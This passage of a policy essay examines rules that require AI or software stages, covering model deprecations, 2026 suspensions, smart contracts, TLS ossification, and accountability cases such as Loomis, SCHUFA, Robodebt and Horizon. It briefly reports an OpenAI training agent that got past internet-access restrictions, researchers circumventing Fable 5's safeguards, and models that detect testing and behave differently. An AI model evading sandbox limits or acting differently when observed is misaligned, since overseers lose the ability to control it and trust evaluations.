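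Pennsylvania's workers' compensation law used a dynamic reference: it required doctors to rate injured workers under "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association, a private body. A rating below 50% could move a worker from total to partial disability, for which payments run for a limited time. The guide was in its fourth edition when the legislature passed the law in 1996, but Mary Ann Protz's doctor used the sixth and rated her at 10%. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck the provision down because the legislature had let a private association change the law as often as it liked, with no policy to guide it and no safeguards. In 2018 the legislature passed a replacement that names the sixth edition, second printing, of April 2009.

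Other courts have accepted such references. The New Mexico Supreme Court upheld one to the same guide in *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital* (1996), partly because a recognised independent body writes the guide and has to keep up with medicine. In *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (2008), which concerns one state adopting another's law, the legal scholar Michael Dorf accepts that dynamic references can save work and produce better rules, but still regards them as delegations of lawmaking power. He adds that the harder a reference is to revoke, the closer it comes to giving up sovereignty. On that view, the housing company's "current version" clause is tolerable while the city can easily repeal it, but much less so once repeal takes a supermajority.

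The constitutional rule in *Protz* doesn't bind private companies, although the limits on directors delegating their decisions raise a similar question. The case for dynamic reference is also weaker for AI models than for medical guides. Doctors, lawyers and unions can compare a new edition of a guide with the old one and object to specific changes. When a supplier updates a model, the customer may get only a paragraph about improved quality. To find out how the update affects its own decisions, the customer has to run old cases through both versions, which is impossible if the supplier has already withdrawn the old one.

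### Named models in 2026

OpenAI keeps a public list of the dates on which it will shut models down in its API, the service through which other software uses them. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is due to shut down in December 2026, after sixteen months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027, and no reason appears on the list. Some versions last much longer. A GPT-4 version from June 2023 was not due to shut down until October 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. A bylaw that named that version could have worked for three years, though the model would have been very old by the end.

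Leaving the version date out of a rule doesn't necessarily help. In *Clarification needed*, another forum post, a customer asked whether the general name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after OpenAI shut down the version dated August 2025, and what it would then point to. OpenAI now lists the same shutdown date for both names, so a drafter who chose the general name hoping it would switch to a newer version would not have got one.

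The effect of a model change can depend on where people use the model, as happened with GPT-5.5. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, ShaggyBeats complained of a change without warning. A reply citing OpenAI's Help Center explained that ChatGPT's Medium, High and Extra High reasoning settings now ran on GPT-5.6 Sol on eligible plans, while GPT-5.5 Instant remained the default for quick answers. In mid-November, GPT-5.5 was still not on the API shutdown list. If a bylaw required "GPT-5.5", an office that used it through the API could have kept complying while an office that used ChatGPT's reasoning settings had stopped, perhaps without noticing.

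A model can change while keeping its name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring* (2026) reports that on 28 May 2026 the company changed GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API to improve its style and quality, with shorter and more natural answers. The change may be harmless, but an agency that required written advice from the model would have begun to get different advice.

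If a rule had referred to the current version, the system it required would have changed even faster. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software releases. Those dates are seven weeks apart, so a board that meets every quarter could have had no meeting while GPT-6.1 Sol was the current version.

Suppliers can also withdraw the tools used to test AI systems. OpenAI has made its evaluation tool read-only and will shut it down on 30 November 2026. It recommends another product, so customers can move their tests, but an institution whose rule names the tool would need to amend the rule first.

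#### A suspension three days after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive barring foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

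The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the technique exposed no capability unique to Anthropic's strongest model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

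Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding work. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A rule that named Fable 5 on launch day would therefore have had a working system for three days, none for almost three weeks, and then a system of the same name that sometimes passed work to another model. If the rule had instead said "Anthropic's current model", lawyers could have argued about whether it meant Opus 4.8 during the gap, since Anthropic's other models stayed available.

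A test would have let an institution move to another supplier in June if another system had already passed it. It would not have kept Fable 5 running, since the directive came even though Anthropic had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government and others before launch.

Suppliers also stop their own systems. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would pause training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use lets the model search files or operate other software. Press reports treated the announcement mainly as a pause in training, so it may not have affected paying customers. But if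 a supplier paused tool use for a model that customers rely on, the model could still answer questions but be unable to open a tender file. A rule that depends only on whether the system is "available" wouldn't cover that.

#### The order to stop using Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and certain other agencies six months to phase it out, according to CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*. The company had refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nobody claimed the models had begun to fail, although the government later cited tasks they had refused to perform.

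Some agencies moved within days. By 2 March the State Department was switching its internal chatbot, StateChat, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now", according to *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI had planned to remove that model from ChatGPT on 13 February, as Tech Digest (2026) reported, though not from the API. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called GPT-4.1 outdated. If StateChat still gets GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, the department faces a second forced replacement in January 2027, less than a year after the first. The speed of the switch doesn't show that an agency could replace a required stage as quickly, because a chatbot that staff can do without is about the easiest thing to replace.

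Removal was more complicated for the Defense Department. On 3 March it formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a 2018 procurement law, and its chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Contractors were also barred from using the products in defence work, so they had to find Claude in other firms' software as well as in their own accounts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the department nevertheless kept using ClaudeGov, the government version, for some time after the designation.

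The courts have since split. On 27 August a federal judge in California permanently barred the administration from enforcing rules meant to cut Anthropic off, and held that it had punished the company for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). A week later the Pentagon still maintained that its designation stood, while the Commerce Secretary described Anthropic and Trump as "in tune" (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one, so the defence restrictions remain in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November,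 when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

The appeals court's reasoning is directly relevant to dynamic reference. The 2018 law covers the risk that a supplier may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter ClaudeGov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. National Law Review notes that, on this reading, any developer who can update an application could count as a risk. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that Congress had threats such as foreign sabotage in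 mind. If the majority's view survives, an American agency whose rule names "the supplier's current version" will depend on the supplier's ability to update the model, which is also what lets the government exclude the supplier.

### When the rule is a program

A city that loses its AI system can ask a court or council for help. A *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain and moves money when its conditions are met, has no such authority above it unless its developers build one in. Some online organisations use smart contracts to govern a shared fund. Token holders vote in proportion to their holdings, and the contract pays out if a proposal passes. Developers could add an AI stage by making payment also require a language model's approval.

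The contract can't normally run the model itself, because many computers on the network must repeat each step and get identical results. A large language model takes too much computation for that, and its answers may vary. Instead, an outside service, called an *oracle*, puts the question to the model and sends back an answer signed with a cryptographic key. The contract checks the signature, so in effect it refers to a key rather than a model. Whoever holds the key can replace the model or make up the answer without changing the contract. Special hardware or cryptographic proofs can show which model produced an answer, though they require extra resources. With such proof, the reference is static, and the model will become outdated.

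It also matters who can change the contract. Developers who want to be able to change the rules later often use a *proxy*, a small contract at a permanent address that passes each request to a second contract containing the rules. An administrator can point the proxy at a new set of rules. The administrator may be one person, a committee whose members must sign jointly, or the token holders, and there is often a waiting period of a few days before a change takes effect. If token holders vote on every payment but two founders control the proxy, the founders can remove the AI stage or make it stricter even if the holders object.

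GenLayer, a blockchain project that its developers have run as a test network, spreads the choice of model more widely. Its contracts can put questions directly to language models. One validator, a computer that checks transactions, proposes an answer, and a group of other validators use their own models to judge whether it is acceptable. A party that disagrees can appeal to a larger group. Because each validator's operator chooses its model, no single supplier can change the procedure. But if most operators switch to a new model in the same month, similar disputes may start to have different outcomes, and the people whose money is at stake will have had no vote on the switch. Many operators may also choose the same two or three models, in which case a suspension like the one in June could disable a large share of validators at once.

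Giving nobody the power to upgrade doesn't solve the problem either. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a shared piece of code on which hundreds of digital wallets from the firm Parity depended. Nobody could point the wallets to a replacement, so more than 500,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, became stuck. A proposal to restore the code by changing Ethereum failed to win enough support. Ethereum's users had agreed to an exceptional change in 2016, after a theft from an investment fund called The DAO, so a rescue is possible, but only if most of the network is willing. A contract that needs approval from a model that no longer exists would be stuck in the same way.

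### How unused options stop working

In all these cases, somebody knows that the rule names a particular system. Protocols can also become fixed because other people's equipment depends on them staying the same. Engineers call this *ossification*, and the standard example is TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic.

When a browser connects to a website, it sends the versions of TLS it supports. A server that doesn't support the newest one is supposed to answer with an older version that both share. Version 1.2 came out in 2008, and its successor ten years later. In the meantime, people installed servers that had never received a higher version number, and some of these servers dropped the connection when they received one. So did some *middleboxes*, the firewalls and filters that companies place between their staff and the internet. The specification allowed for new versions, but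 the provision had stopped working because nobody used it.

The designers of TLS 1.3 got around this by making it look like TLS 1.2. A browser that supports 1.3 still gives its version as 1.2 in the original version field, and lists the versions it really supports in a separate extension that older servers ignore. The designers also made the opening exchange look like the resumption of a 1.2 session, including messages that no longer have a function. Every connection still has to include the old version field, even though it is now useless.

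In RFC 8701 (2020), David Benjamin of Google describes GREASE, a way to stop this from happening again. It reserves a set of meaningless values, and browsers insert some of them at random into the lists they send. Correct software ignores values it doesn't recognise. Faulty software breaks when its developer first tests it with a real browser, while the fault is still easy to fix. In RFC 9170 (2021), *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, Martin Thomson and Tommy Pauly argue more generally that the ability to change a protocol depends on regularly using its mechanisms for change. They prefer real use to meaningless values, which test only whether software ignores something new, not whether it can handle a real change.

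The first half of this applies quite well to institutions. The auditors, insurers and road fund that cite the city's bid score act like middleboxes. Each may reject an award that arrives without a number between 0 and 100, even though the ordinance allows scoring by hand when the system is down. If no one has used that clause in eight years, the city won't discover the problem until it needs the clause. The disguise also has a counterpart, since a city that returned to human scoring might have to turn three officials' judgement into a number out of 100 just to satisfy other organizations' forms.

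Regular practice is harder for institutions to copy from TLS. A browser can send a meaningless value with almost no effort, and this harms no one if the server handles it correctly. A city that runs every tenth tender by hand has to pay the officials, and a losing bidder may reasonably ask whether the AI system would have produced a different winner. The city could score the same bids both ways and use only one result. That would be fairer but would test less, because auditors and insurers would never have to accept the other result. A bad award may also take years to discover, whereas TLS failures show up within seconds.

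A few browser makers could also change a large share of the world's TLS connections with one update, and the makers of faulty middleboxes had little to gain from blocking the change. The city has no comparable way to make its insurer revise a form, and its scoring supplier has a strong incentive to argue that the last manual exercise went badly.

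## Who answers for a decision that had to pass through an AI system?

A supplier's update can turn an approval into a refusal overnight, and the person refused will want to know whom to ask about it. A compulsory AI stage makes it harder to establish who is responsible, because everyone involved can truthfully say that they did not control part of the decision. American and European courts have begun to work out who must explain a score, and to whom. Two scandals over much older software, Australia's Robodebt and the British Post Office's Horizon, suggest that establishing responsibility can take a long time when officials treat a computer's output as settled.

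### What accountability requires

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses a definition of accountability associated with Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. An agent is accountable to a *forum* if the forum can demand information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. The forum may be a court, a parliament, a manager or the voters. Kun's example is Magna Carta, under which any four of twenty-five elected barons could take a complaint to the king, and the twenty-five could enforce their rights by force of arms. He adds that there is no accountability without a sanction, so publishing an explanation on a website isn't enough.

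An AI system can't be the agent in this relation. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) point out in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that bureaucracies control their staff partly through penalties people care about, such as losing a job or a promotion. Software has nothing like that to lose. Kazakhstan's SKAI is not a legal person, so it couldn't be sued even if it cast a deciding vote, but prosecutors can pursue the people behind a system, as they have at Albania's AKSHI.

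### One refused benefit

Suppose a statute allows an agency to pay a carer's allowance only if an AI system rates the applicant's duties at 50 or more. Maria looks after her father, who has dementia. She scores 46, and an official signs the refusal. The score is too low because the system counts nights as rest, although her father wakes her four times a night.

| Who | What they can truthfully say | Who can hold them to account |
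|---|---|---|
| Legislator | We required a score, but we didn't choose this system or decide how it treats nights | Voters, every few years and on every issue at once |
| Agency | The law makes us use a score, and only the supplier knows how it works | Courts, auditors and parliament |
| Official | I had no power to pay anyone below 50 | A manager, who would object to a payment but not to a refusal |
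| Supplier | We delivered what the agency ordered, and the agency decides claims | The agency, under a contract to which Maria is not a party |
| Model | Nothing that counts as an answer; it may generate an explanation that doesn't match how it produced the score | Nobody |

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI. The mandate makes it worse in two ways. If the agency had bought the system by choice, it would have to defend the purchase. If the official had been free to depart from the score, Maria could at least have asked why a doctor's letter about the nights made no difference.

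Maria's appeal may also achieve less than she expects. A tribunal that hears a benefit appeal can often remake the decision itself. But here the law makes a score of 50 a condition of payment, so even if the tribunal has the information and the discussion, and believes everything she says, it might have no effective remedy and only be able to send her claim back to the same system.

A legislature can prevent some of this by specifying who is responsible for automated decisions. Australia's social security law treats a decision made by a computer program as a decision of the department's secretary. Without such a clause, a court may find that no decision was made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office had sent a man a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive the interest on his debt. A majority of Australia's Full Federal Court held that the letter was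 not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. By contrast, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

### Loomis: a secret score with warnings

The leading American ruling on secret scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the COMPAS rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

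Northpointe, the developer, treated the weights in COMPAS as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check whether his sentence rested on accurate information. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report and argue that other evidence contradicted the score. It allowed courts to consider COMPAS but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must state other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must carry written warnings about the secrecy of the weights, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin, and research suggesting that the tool may wrongly rate more minority offenders as high-risk.

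The judge thus answers for a score that neither he nor the defendant can fully examine. Loomis could correct a wrong number of arrests, but he couldn't challenge the weight the program gave to arrests. The duty to give independent reasons is also easy to meet. The trial judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, but nobody can test the claim, and a judge who had relied heavily on the score could say the same in good faith.

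In her concurring opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to put a meaningful process of reasoning about the COMPAS tool on the record. She also complained that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS because the lawyers had few answers when it repeatedly asked them how the tool worked. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the ruling failed to protect defendants' right to due process.

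The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis* in 2017. In *State v. Walls*, decided the same year, a Kansas trial court had used a risk assessment to set probation conditions and refused to show the defendant more than a summary. The Kansas Court of Appeals held that he was entitled to the full assessment. Also in 2017, a federal judge in Texas allowed a trial on Houston teachers' claim that the school district was putting their jobs at risk with secret performance scores. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. These rulings give people more to inspect than *Loomis* did, though neither binds courts across the country.

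### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

European judges approached the problem through data protection law. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gave a bank a negative report on a woman identified in the judgment as OQ, and the bank refused her a loan. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions. The bank couldn't explain the score either, since banks generally don't know how the agency calculates it.

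Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's calculation of a person's score was such a decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would escape the rules because it had not made that decision, and the bank could not give the explanation the rules require.

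Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal analysis site, notes that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could count as a decision at one bank and as background at another, depending on how much the loan officers consider anything else. This tests a required stage more thoroughly than asking whether a human signed the letter. It doesn't forbid such stages, though. A national law can authorise automated decisions if it provides safeguards, including the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision.

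In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case that began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that the person affected must get an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the protected information to the authority or court, which decides how much to pass on. This rule lets someone other than the supplier examine how the system works, which no one managed to do in *Loomis*.

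German courts then disagreed about when the right to an explanation arises. The administrative court in Wiesbaden required the data protection authority to make SCHUFA explain the factors and weights behind one consumer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. But the higher regional court in Bamberg held in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) that creating or sending a score did not by itself give rise to that right.

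On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in four cases against SCHUFA that claimants must show that the score was decisive for someone's decision about a contract with them. The court will presume this if they establish that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that a refusal followed soon after, according to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* notes that several regional courts had required more of claimants. The four claimants must now return to the court in Dresden, which had ordered disclosure without checking whether any of them had been refused a contract.

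*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the digital-policy site netzpolitik.org, welcomes the presumption because it stops the bank and SCHUFA from passing responsibility to each other. It objects that people still get an explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. That condition may not matter for much longer in credit scoring, because a new German law requires SCHUFA to explain its methods from 20 November 2026, whether or not anyone has been harmed, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026).

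The *SCHUFA* test has led to opposite results in Austria. The Austrian Data Protection Authority (2025) upheld a complaint against the credit agency KSV1870 over a consumer's application to an energy company. It barred the agency from scoring him for automated decisions without his consent, according to the privacy blog datenschutz notizen. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court cleared AMAS, a system the public employment service built to estimate jobseekers' prospects, because advisers kept full authority to decide (Eurofound (2025)).

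The data protection authority had banned AMAS in 2020. It conceded that internal guidelines gave advisers the last word, but argued that the guidelines weren't binding and that no court could review them (Verwaltungsgerichtshof 2023, an earlier ruling by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court in the same dispute). The objection has some force, because officials' power to override a system is weak evidence of how far it influences them, as the Kentucky bail figures showed. The employment service's win came too late to revive the project, because it had deleted the data after the ban (The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*).

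### Robodebt

Neither Robodebt nor Horizon depended on modern AI. Robodebt's central operation was division by 26, and Horizon was an accounting system from the 1990s. They matter here because officials used their output as if someone had already verified it.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, while the tax office records income by the year. Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016, spread the yearly figure evenly across all 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work and claims benefits for the other half. She reports everything correctly. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. The government demanded money back from people in her position unless they could disprove the debt,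 sometimes with payslips several years old.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that departmental lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging didn't comply with the law. From 2017, some tribunal members said the same when they set debts aside. The tribunal didn't publish those rulings, and the government didn't appeal them, so no higher court considered the question. The tribunal worked for individual applicants, but it didn't hold the scheme as a whole to account.

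The averaging stopped only after test cases in the Federal Court. The government wiped the debt of one woman who sued, and in November 2019 conceded that it had no lawful basis for the debt of another, Deanna Amato. When he approved a later class action settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

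Taxpayers bore most of that cost. A public service inquiry found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct, on 97 counts between them. It could not penalise those who had left or investigate ministers, and nobody was dismissed. In February 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission opened an investigation into six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, after first declining to. The people with debts suffered earlier and more severely. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

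The clause that makes the secretary answerable for automated decisions was in force throughout. Naming someone who must answer does not help much if no forum considers the general question.

### Horizon

The Post Office began introducing Horizon, built by a company that became part of Fujitsu, in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most Post Office branches, under contracts that made them liable for many kinds of loss. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office told them to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in cases that the Post Office brought itself. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, over a supposed shortfall of about £74,000.

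English law made it hard to defend such cases. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, which the Law Commission had criticised as burdensome, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked correctly unless there was evidence that it didn't. A sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu held the error records, and the Post Office told many defendants that nobody else had reported problems. Germany's new presumption about credit scores instead helps the claimant, who doesn't have to prove what only the company knows.

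Computer Weekly reported sub-postmasters' complaints in 2009. A group led by Alan Bates kept campaigning, and independent accountants later found defects in Horizon. The decisive step was a High Court case in which 555 claimants obtained Fujitsu's internal records. In December 2019, twenty years after Horizon was introduced, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that it had contained bugs capable of causing shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert transactions that looked as though someone in the branch had made them.

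The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams reported in July 2025 that about 10,000 people were eligible for redress and that at least 13 may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Compensation, paid by the government, had by then passed £1 billion. Fujitsu had accepted a moral duty to contribute but had not done so by the end of 2025, when police were still investigating and had charged nobody. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, lost an honour. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption.

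### The person nearest the machine

The sub-postmasters were in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a term she coined for other cases. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human closest to an automated system often takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and that this protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of the paper's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the crew. Much of the discussion focused on the pilots' errors, and less on the automation that had left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude.

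The pattern can also occur when the human is at fault. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety operator had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving.

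Other people worry that officials will use the tool to avoid blame. Schmitz and Bryson explain that Weber's ideal civil servant gives up some freedom to act on personal judgement and in return carries little or no blame for decisions that comply with the rules. If the rules include an AI stage, following its output counts as complying with them. An official who departs from the output and turns out to be wrong has to defend a personal choice. This incentive seems to have influenced Kentucky's bail judges.

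*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors judge doctors who follow or reject an AI system's advice. About 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose patient was harmed. When the system had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who followed it more leniently than one who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual treatment, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care received no similar leniency. The study used short written scenarios rather than trials, but a hospital lawyer could still take it as a reason to advise doctors against overriding the system.

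The two worries are compatible. Horizon protected the investigators, who could say that the records showed a shortfall, and exposed the sub-postmasters, who had to use a system they couldn't inspect. An official who follows the output is usually safe while the error stays hidden. Once it becomes public, the institution has a reason to ask why that official didn't notice it, particularly if the rules provided for human oversight. In Maria's case, the official who signed the refusal is safe today but might be the first person a minister blames if newspapers report on her father's nights.

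Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI makes such gaps inevitable. They call the gaps "ethics sinks", structures in which responsibility is lost, and attribute them to choices about the technology and the institution around it. Their remedy includes clear human lines of responsibility and staff who can verify that a system works. This seems right but incomplete, because the people who design the AI stage have little reason to close the gap if they also benefit from it.

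### The case for logs and fixed criteria

A required system could also make officials easier to hold to account. A human who refuses Maria may leave one vague sentence in the file, or give a reason he thought of afterwards. Software can record, for every case, the data it received, the version that ran, the score and the time. It also applies the same criteria to everyone, so an auditor can look for patterns across thousands of refusals. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument about bias. An investigator with access to an algorithm can rerun last year's decision about a candidate with only her sex changed, which is impossible with a human employer.

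Uniformity can make a system's errors easier to challenge. Robodebt applied one unlawful method to hundreds of thousands of people, so a single test case was enough to undermine all of those debts. No single case could have done that if a thousand officials had each made their own mistakes.

Logs help only if they exist and the right people can read them. Schmitz and Bryson warn that digital systems don't automatically produce the records that accountability needs or protect them from alteration. Horizon produced plenty of records, but the Post Office often prosecuted without obtaining the fuller audit data, and a record that attributes a remote transaction to the branch is worse than none. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A benefits dispute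 can easily take longer than that, and Robodebt reached back several years.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) proposes a useful test: whether overseers can evaluate a system independently. He rates accountability for COMPAS as "strained" because trade secrecy blocks information and no forum regularly makes the developer justify errors. Yet the tool is simple enough for a statistician to audit, so forced disclosure would help considerably. He gives American regulation of AI medical devices his top rating for accountability. Manufacturers must submit evidence before they can sell a device, a public database collects reports of harm, and the regulator can order recalls. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgment, but the contrast fits the cases here. The department behind Robodebt had a warning from its own lawyers, and Fujitsu had Horizon's error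 records, but in both cases the people affected had to go to court before the institution responded.

Disclosure is less useful for the most capable models. Rost cites evidence that some recent models detect when someone is testing them and behave differently, in which case an auditor may see behavior that claimants never encounter. Even without that problem, a full log of a language model's inputs and outputs doesn't show why it produced one score and not another.

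Maria's log would show that the system had received her form and returned a score of 46, but not that it counts nights as rest. To find that out, her expert would have to rerun the claim with the night care entered as daytime work and see whether the score passed 50. That takes money and access to the version of the system that refused her, which the supplier may have shut down before the tribunal sits.

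## What has it taken to remove a tool that rules depended on?

Australia's government could end Robodebt's averaging by telling one department to stop. Removing a tool takes much longer when many people have written it into their own rules and contracts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission was still taking credit ratings out of its rules thirteen years after Congress told it to, and investors still rely heavily on them. LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, ended seven years after Britain's regulator announced that it would stop supporting it. Neither tool involved AI, but WISeR, a pilot in the US Medicare programme, does. Its opponents have tried to stop it since before it began and have so far failed, even though little outside the pilot depends on it.

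### Credit ratings

A credit rating is a grade, such as AAA or BB, that a private agency gives a bond or a borrower to show how likely investors are to get their money back. American bank regulators began using ratings in the 1930s, but the modern system dates from 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revised its rule on how much capital a brokerage must hold. Brokerages had to deduct part of their bonds' value in case prices fell. The SEC allowed a smaller deduction if at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" rated the bond in one of their top four categories.

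The SEC did not define that phrase. Its staff decided by letter which agencies qualified, starting with Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and Congress did not define the phrase until 2006. By then other officials had used it in rules on money market funds, banks and pension funds, because it saved them from writing their own credit test.

Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, so an agency that grades harshly risks losing business. The big agencies rated Enron a sound investment until four days before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress held hearings, but the references to ratings stayed in the rules. The mortgage crisis was much harder to overlook. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

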